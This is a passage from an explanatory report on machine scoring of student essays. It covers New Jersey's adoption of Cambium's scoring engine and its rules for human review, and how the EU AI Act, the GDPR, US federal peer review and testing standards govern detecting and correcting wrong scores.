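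New Jersey had gone through a similar change a few years earlier. Jeffrey Hauger, the state's director of assessments from 2010 to 2018, said in a story carried by Government Technology that, starting in about 2016, one person and one engine scored each piece of student writing. If their scores were far apart, a second person read it. Under Governor Phil Murphy, who left office in January 2026, the education department relied more and more on the engine. By 2025 the engine alone scored about 90 percent of essays, including those on the high school exit exam.

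In spring 2026 New Jersey introduced new tests from Cambium, which also operates the Texas engine, under a two-year contract worth $58.7 million. Cambium planned to train its scoring engine on human scores from practice tests that students took in October and November 2025. Its proposal assumed that 25 percent of answers would go to human scorers, whom Measurement Incorporated would supply and train. The plan called for more human scoring than the year before, so the news that the state would use AI to score most student writing was slightly misleading. The department doesn't seem to have published the share that people actually scored.

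The new design leaves less writing to score. According to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, each student writes one essay, which gets separate scores for composition and conventions, and the mathematics tests have no extended written answers. With only one essay, a scoring error can't be offset by an opposite error on a second essay.

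New Jersey's reading and mathematics tests are adaptive, but its writing test isn't, because it has only one task. An Ohio official had once given adaptive testing as a reason for machine scoring, but New Jersey's essay doesn't need an instant score. Having people score it would cost more and take longer without affecting the adaptive questions.

### Who should get a human reader

Steve Beatty, president of the New Jersey Education Association, the state's largest teachers' union, wanted trained educators to do the scoring. If the state used machine scoring, he wanted a person to reassess the writing of every student who failed the machine-scored sections. Julie Borst of Save Our Schools New Jersey, a group that has long opposed high-stakes tests, worried about students with unusual writing styles and said that many parents did not know machines were scoring essays.

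The department's spokesman, Michael Yaple, replied that the system would flag "unusual" or "borderline" answers for people to review and regularly compare the engine's scores with human ones. He also stressed that Cambium does not use generative AI. This addresses the worry that a chatbot might make something up, but the errors in Massachusetts didn't require a chatbot, and the system may not flag an essay that reaches the engine incomplete. Yaple wouldn't comment on other states' problems. The new education commissioner, Lily Laux, who had helped design the Texas testing system in her previous job, didn't respond to the reporter's request for comment.

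Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a nonprofit consulting firm, thought that machine scoring made financial sense but that states shouldn't rely on it too much. He asked whether the training had been good enough in Texas, where Dallas had won higher scores on many of the tests it sent for rescoring. He was comfortable with an engine scoring about 80 percent of writing. By that standard, New Jersey had gone too far in 2025, but its plan for 2026 was acceptable. The overall share doesn't show which essays people read, though. A state could have people score 20 percent at random and never check most of the scores that decide whether a student passes.

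Beatty's proposal does concentrate on those scores, though it would be expensive for the younger grades. More than half of third graders fell short of the English standard in 2026, so people might have to read more than half of that grade's essays. It seems much more practical for the graduation test, which students take once in eleventh grade before any retakes. (Those who fail can also use another approved test or submit a portfolio.)

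New Jersey adopted a far narrower rule. An essay automatically gets a human review if it received the lowest possible score on both rubrics and the student's English score is within two points of passing, which is 450 on the graduation test. This would catch the error if a student with 448 or 449 had wrongly received the minimum for a decent essay.

A serious scoring error can push a student well below 448. Suppose that wrongly giving an essay the minimum lowers a student's final score by ten points. The students who fail because of the error should have scored between 450 and 459, but instead they get between 440 and 449. A person will review the essays of those with 448 or 449, but not the others. The larger the error, the smaller the share of these students who get a review. A student with 449 doesn't get one either if the essay scored just above the minimum on one rubric. Texas also rescores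 near misses automatically, but without this condition.

It would be safer to recalculate each student's result with a reasonable essay score, and have a person read every minimum-scoring essay that could change that result. This would take more readers than the present rule but many fewer than Beatty's.

Reports on the graduation test give families one clue to a possible scoring error, the average composition score of students who scored exactly 450. If that average is 3 and a student with good reading results received the minimum, the family has reason to ask the school to look into it. New Jersey's guidance describes these reports but doesn't seem to offer schools the essays themselves. The teacher in Lowell found the zero by reading students' essays.

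### Late results from a new test

New Jersey's 2026 results were unusually slow, even though machine scoring is supposed to speed them up. Students finished the main tests on May 29, and districts received the reports 16 weeks later, on September 18. Newark families had to wait until about October 7 for their children's scores, and educators there began the school year without results they normally use to plan teacher training, according to Chalkbeat's *Newark’s delayed state test scores should reach families in October* (2026).

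The scoring engine probably did not cause the delay. A new test needs new cut scores, and the state could not report results until its board of education had adopted them. According to the New Jersey Department of Education's *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports* (2026), the board adopted the cut scores for the main tests on September 9 and the reports came out nine days later; for the graduation test, the gap was 12 days. The department promises the spring 2027 results from the main tests by June 30, which will better show how much time machine scoring saves.

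Officials warned against comparing the first statewide results with those of earlier years. Lisa Haberl, the department's executive director of teaching and learning, called the new results "a new starting point", according to Chalkbeat's *Fewer than half of NJ third graders meet reading standards* (2026). Chalkbeat's *State test scores for Newark are out* (2026) reported that 35.7 percent of Newark students met the English standard, down from 41.7 percent, and 30.1 percent met the mathematics standard, up from 27 percent.

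The engine may not explain the difference. It scored essays in English and nothing in mathematics, but the state had changed almost everything else at the same time.

| | Before | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in reading and mathematics | The same for all students | Adapted to each student's answers |
| Learning standards | From 2016 | From 2023 |
| Cut scores | Old | New in both subjects |
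| Contractor | Pearson | Cambium |
| Essays scored by machine alone | About 90% in 2025 | About 75% planned |

The new cut scores alone could account for Newark's result. If scores follow a bell curve, raising the English cut score by only 0.16 standard deviations would reduce the share of students above it from 41.7 to 35.7 percent, even if students read and wrote as well as before. The board could just as easily have set the mathematics cut score a little lower relative to students' performance. Essay scoring would have to become much harsher to produce the same fall, because the essay is only part of the English result. The scoring may still have changed, but it is impossible to tell from the pass rates.

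New Jersey will still calculate growth percentiles for 2026. These rank each student against others in the state who had similar scores in earlier years. The department argues that they remain meaningful because a new test or scoring method affects all the students being compared. The ranks would stay the same if the engine lowered everyone's score equally, but not if it underrated a style of writing that is common in certain schools. Students at those schools would fall behind others with the same past scores and appear to have learned less. The state also uses the median growth percentile in evaluating teachers, so some teachers could be rated lower as a result.

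The state could find out fairly cheaply whether the scoring changed. People could rescore a random sample of the 2026 essays, and the department could publish how far their scores differed from the engine's, overall and by student group. The department could also have a single group of readers score essays from 2025 and 2026 without knowing the original scores. This would show whether the scoring in either year was harsher than the readers', regardless of any change to the cut scores.

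## Laws and professional standards for machine scoring as of late 2026

The existing rules mostly cover how agencies test and monitor a scoring engine, what they tell students, and when a person must be able to step in. No European or federal American law sets a minimum rate at which an engine must agree with human scorers.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text with the latest changes marked. The Act includes evaluating learning outcomes among its "high-risk" uses. An agency may use a high-risk system, but both it and its supplier must meet a long list of requirements.

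The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The system doesn't have to write text or keep learning after release. The Texas engine would therefore count as AI in Europe, even if Texas officials call it something else.

The EU's AI Act also covers organizations outside the EU, including those in Australia, England, New Zealand and the American states, if the output of their systems is used in the EU. ETS would probably have to comply for the TOEFL, because European universities use its scores in admissions.

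The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this category to assessments that count toward a decision about a student's education or career. An engine that only gives feedback on practice essays would fall outside it, and an engine for a test like NAPLAN, which no student passes or fails, might too.

The "provider" is the company or agency that develops an engine and supplies it, or uses it under its own name. It must test the engine against measures and thresholds set in advance, consider the effects on people under 18, look for bias in the training data and state the engine's accuracy in its instructions. The training data must be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The requirement about errors is hard to apply to essays, because two trained readers may disagree about a score without either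 being wrong.

Under the Act, the provider of a system used in education assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to test the scoring engine. The Act would not have provided the independent investigators Les Perelman wanted in Australia.

The organization that uses the engine, called the "deployer", must monitor it, put competent people in charge of overseeing it, and tell students that it is being used on their essays. The last duty would address the complaint in New Jersey that many parents didn't know machines were scoring essays. A public body must also assess the risks to fundamental rights and plan how to handle complaints before it first uses the engine. An agency that builds its own engine, as New Zealand's did, would have both sets of duties.

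The people overseeing the engine must be able to override a score or stop the engine, but nobody has to read any particular share of the essays. An EU country could let an engine score most essays alone, which Ofqual's sole-marker rule forbids in England.

Agencies often retrain engines, and the Act allows this if the provider planned the change in its original assessment. Refitting the same model on each year's essays could qualify, but replacing a feature-based engine with a language model probably could not and might require a new assessment.

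### The delayed start

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to December 2, 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that the amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the changes mainly to delays in the technical standards that explain how to comply, and in the national authorities and assessment arrangements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others. Providers must give their engines an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but no official standard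 yet defines what that means.

Systems on the market before December 2027 are generally exempt from these duties unless they change substantially, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A ministry that bought a scoring engine in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before the duties applied, provided it did not significantly change the design.

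The delay is understandable, since a company can't follow standards that don't exist. But several duties, such as telling students about the engine or keeping records of what it did, don't depend on a technical standard, and the EU could have started those on time.

### Whether a human check changes the legal position

The European Commission argues in its draft that adding a human check does not take an engine out of the high-risk category, because the category depends on the system's purpose and the check doesn't change that. The Commission would also treat connected components as one system if together they influence a decision, so a company could not avoid the rules by describing its copying filter or routing model as a separate administrative tool.

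An exemption covers systems that only support human work. The European Commission's page of examples, *Education and vocational training*, includes a tool that flags unusual patterns in teachers' grading for a person to investigate. AQA has a similar plan to look for examiners whose marking is unusual overall. However, the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their performance or behavior. AQA's model checks examiners by predicting the mark for each student's answer, and it is unclear whether that counts as profiling the student.

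Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 2017 *Nowak* case that a candidate's exam answers are personal data. A failing score that denies a student a qualification would presumably be significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

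An agency may still make such decisions if a national law authorizes them and protects the student's rights and interests. It can also rely on the student's explicit consent or on a contract that makes the decision necessary, but neither fits a compulsory state exam well. The regulation's preamble advises against making such decisions about children.

A human check near the cut score helps only the students whose essays a person reads. Suppose an EU country copied New Zealand's original plan for an engine to score 50,000 scripts and people to re-mark the 20,000 nearest the cut score. The decisions on those 20,000 would no longer be solely automated, as long as the markers had real power to change the result. No person would have considered the work of the other 30,000 students. It would be a weak defence for the agency to say that people chose the cut score and approved the results as a whole,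 because none of those people decided anything about an individual student.

Students whom the engine failed by a wide margin would have the strongest claim under Article 22. A human marker would probably fail most of them too, but not a student whose good essay the engine had wrongly given a zero, as happened in Massachusetts.

The table shows how the two laws would probably apply to arrangements used elsewhere, if a pass or qualification depended on the score.

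| Arrangement | High-risk under the AI Act? | Solely automated under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Engine scores most essays alone | Yes | Yes, for essays nobody reads |
| Engine scores, and people re-mark near the cut score | Yes | Yes, for essays nobody re-marks |
| Final score averages a person's score and the engine's | Yes | No |
| Person scores, and the engine only triggers a second reading | Unclear, because of the profiling rule | No |

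The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organizations can now generally make significant decisions by machine alone if they tell the person, allow a challenge and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so machine scores would still count if someone merely approved a list of them.

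An English exam board that let an engine mark alone would break Ofqual's rule even if it offered every student a human re-mark, though that offer might satisfy data protection law. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Williamson lists five principles that guide its regulators, including "contestability and redress", which means people should be able to challenge a decision and have a wrong one corrected.

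### Federal peer review in the United States

American states face no similar law for scoring engines, but federal education law requires their reading, mathematics and science tests to be valid and reliable and to follow recognized professional standards. In a process called peer review, the state sends documents to the US Department of Education, outside experts examine them, and the department decides whether the test meets its requirements. The department also reviews English-proficiency tests such as TELPAS in Texas.

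The department's 2018 guide to the process mentions machine scoring of constructed responses and suggests that states submit two kinds of evidence. One describes how developers built, tested and monitored the engine. The other compares machine scores with human ones, for instance through audits, rescores, and agreement rates for different student groups and achievement levels.

The guide gives these as examples of acceptable evidence and sets no required agreement rate. The Texas technical report on spring 2024, with its random sample and comparisons by student group, is close to what the guide describes.

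If the evidence is inadequate, the department usually asks for more. It can also put conditions on the state's federal grant for schools with many poor students, and the law allows it to withhold the part that pays for state administration. These measures don't change any student's score. Peer review is a reasonable way to find out whether a state has a proper scoring system, but it is too slow and general to catch a fault in one summer's results.

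### State laws

Texas's House Bill 8, passed in 2025, is the clearest recent example of a state legislature dealing directly with machine scoring. It requires humans to rescore certain tests but does not ban AI scoring. No state appears to have enacted a ban in 2025 or 2026.

In most states, the contract with the testing company probably matters more than any statute about AI. Its terms, which parents may never see, can specify how many essays people must read, what agreement rate the engine must reach and what the company owes if it makes a mistake.

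### Professional standards

The main American guidance is the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, which three organizations publish jointly: the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition was written before generative models, but much of it applies to them. It asks testing organizations to:

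- document the theory and evidence behind a scoring algorithm, and what answers at each score level look like
- collect evidence that scores on constructed responses mean the same thing for different groups of students
- monitor the quality of scoring, and correct any systematic source of error
- send a corrected report, with the reason for the correction, to everyone known to have received a materially wrong score

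The first item goes beyond agreement rates, since developers would have to explain why the features their engine measures deserve credit.

The International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers, an industry group, issued guidelines for technology-based assessment in 2022. These include advice on automated scoring of constructed responses and cover broadly the same concerns about validity, fairness, quality control and openness. Newer guidance is coming from a group within the National Council on Measurement in Education that wants to establish ethical standards for AI. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), written by members of that group, discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Some of those members work for ETS and Cambium Assessment, which gives the group useful experience but also means that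 sellers of scoring engines are helping to write guidance for their own products.

Professional standards bind an agency only if a law or contract adopts them. In the United States, the federal requirement to follow recognized standards gives them some legal weight, although a parent can't sue a state just for ignoring one. Courts can also use them to judge whether an agency followed good practice, if an expert witness explains them.

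### Who must fix a wrong score

A good test of these rules is how they would apply if the Massachusetts error, which gave wrong scores to a small share of essays, happened again in an American state, or in an EU country after the AI Act's duties had started.

| | EU AI Act | GDPR | Federal peer review | 2014 testing standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Provider and deployer must monitor the engine | Agency must take reasonable steps to keep data accurate | State must show that it monitors scoring | Scoring organization should monitor quality |
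| Tell families | No specific duty to report a wrong score | No general duty to announce it | No specific duty | Yes, if they received a materially wrong score |
| Correct the scores | Provider must fix the engine | Agency must correct inaccurate data | No duty toward individual students | Yes |
| Pay | Fines possible, but no compensation | Compensation possible if a violation caused damage | No compensation | Not covered |

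**Detection.** The AI Act requires monitoring but doesn't specify a method, so an agency could rely on average agreement with human scorers, which would probably miss a fault this small. Logs might help more. If the engine had recorded how much text it received for each essay, the provider could quickly list every essay that had arrived blank or incomplete. The Act requires logs, though not necessarily this detailed, and the parties may delete them after six months unless another rule or the system's purpose requires keeping them longer. If a teacher noticed an odd score a year later, the logs might be gone.

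Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a scoring engine endangers fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also report any "serious incident", which includes a breach of EU law meant to protect those rights. A lawyer could argue that wrong scores qualify because data protection is a fundamental right, but an agency could reply that a quickly corrected technical fault is not serious enough. Even if the lawyer won, the report would go to the provider and the regulator rather than to students. The Act's duty to tell students that an engine is in use doesn't include telling them that it failed.

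The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. In *Nowak*, the court said that candidates can't use this right to improve wrong answers after the exam, but it gave lost pages and mixed-up scripts as examples of real inaccuracies. A candidate should therefore be able to have a zero based on half an essay corrected, but probably not a 3 that another careful reader would have made a 4. FERPA, the American student privacy law, similarly distinguishes a wrongly recorded grade from a grade that a parent disputes.

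Under the GDPR, an agency that corrects a score must also, where practical, tell universities and any other organizations that received the old one. It should not wait for each student to ask, because most students can't know that their score is wrong.

The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking most of these duties, and each country decides whether to fine its public bodies. The fines don't compensate students, but a student could claim under the GDPR for damage such as a lost university place. The student would have to show that the agency violated the regulation and that the violation caused the loss.

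In the United States, compensation depends mostly on contracts and ordinary lawsuits. After a contractor's scoring error wrongly failed about 8,000 Minnesota students on a mathematics test in 2000, the company, by then part of Pearson, agreed to pay up to $7 million to settle their claims. Texas penalized ETS under its contract, but that money went to the state.

None of these rules clearly settles who pays to look for unconfirmed errors. The Texas rescore fee may be fair for a second opinion on a borderline essay, but when a scoring engine has malfunctioned, the agency and its contractor should pay to find the affected students because they are much better placed than families to do so.
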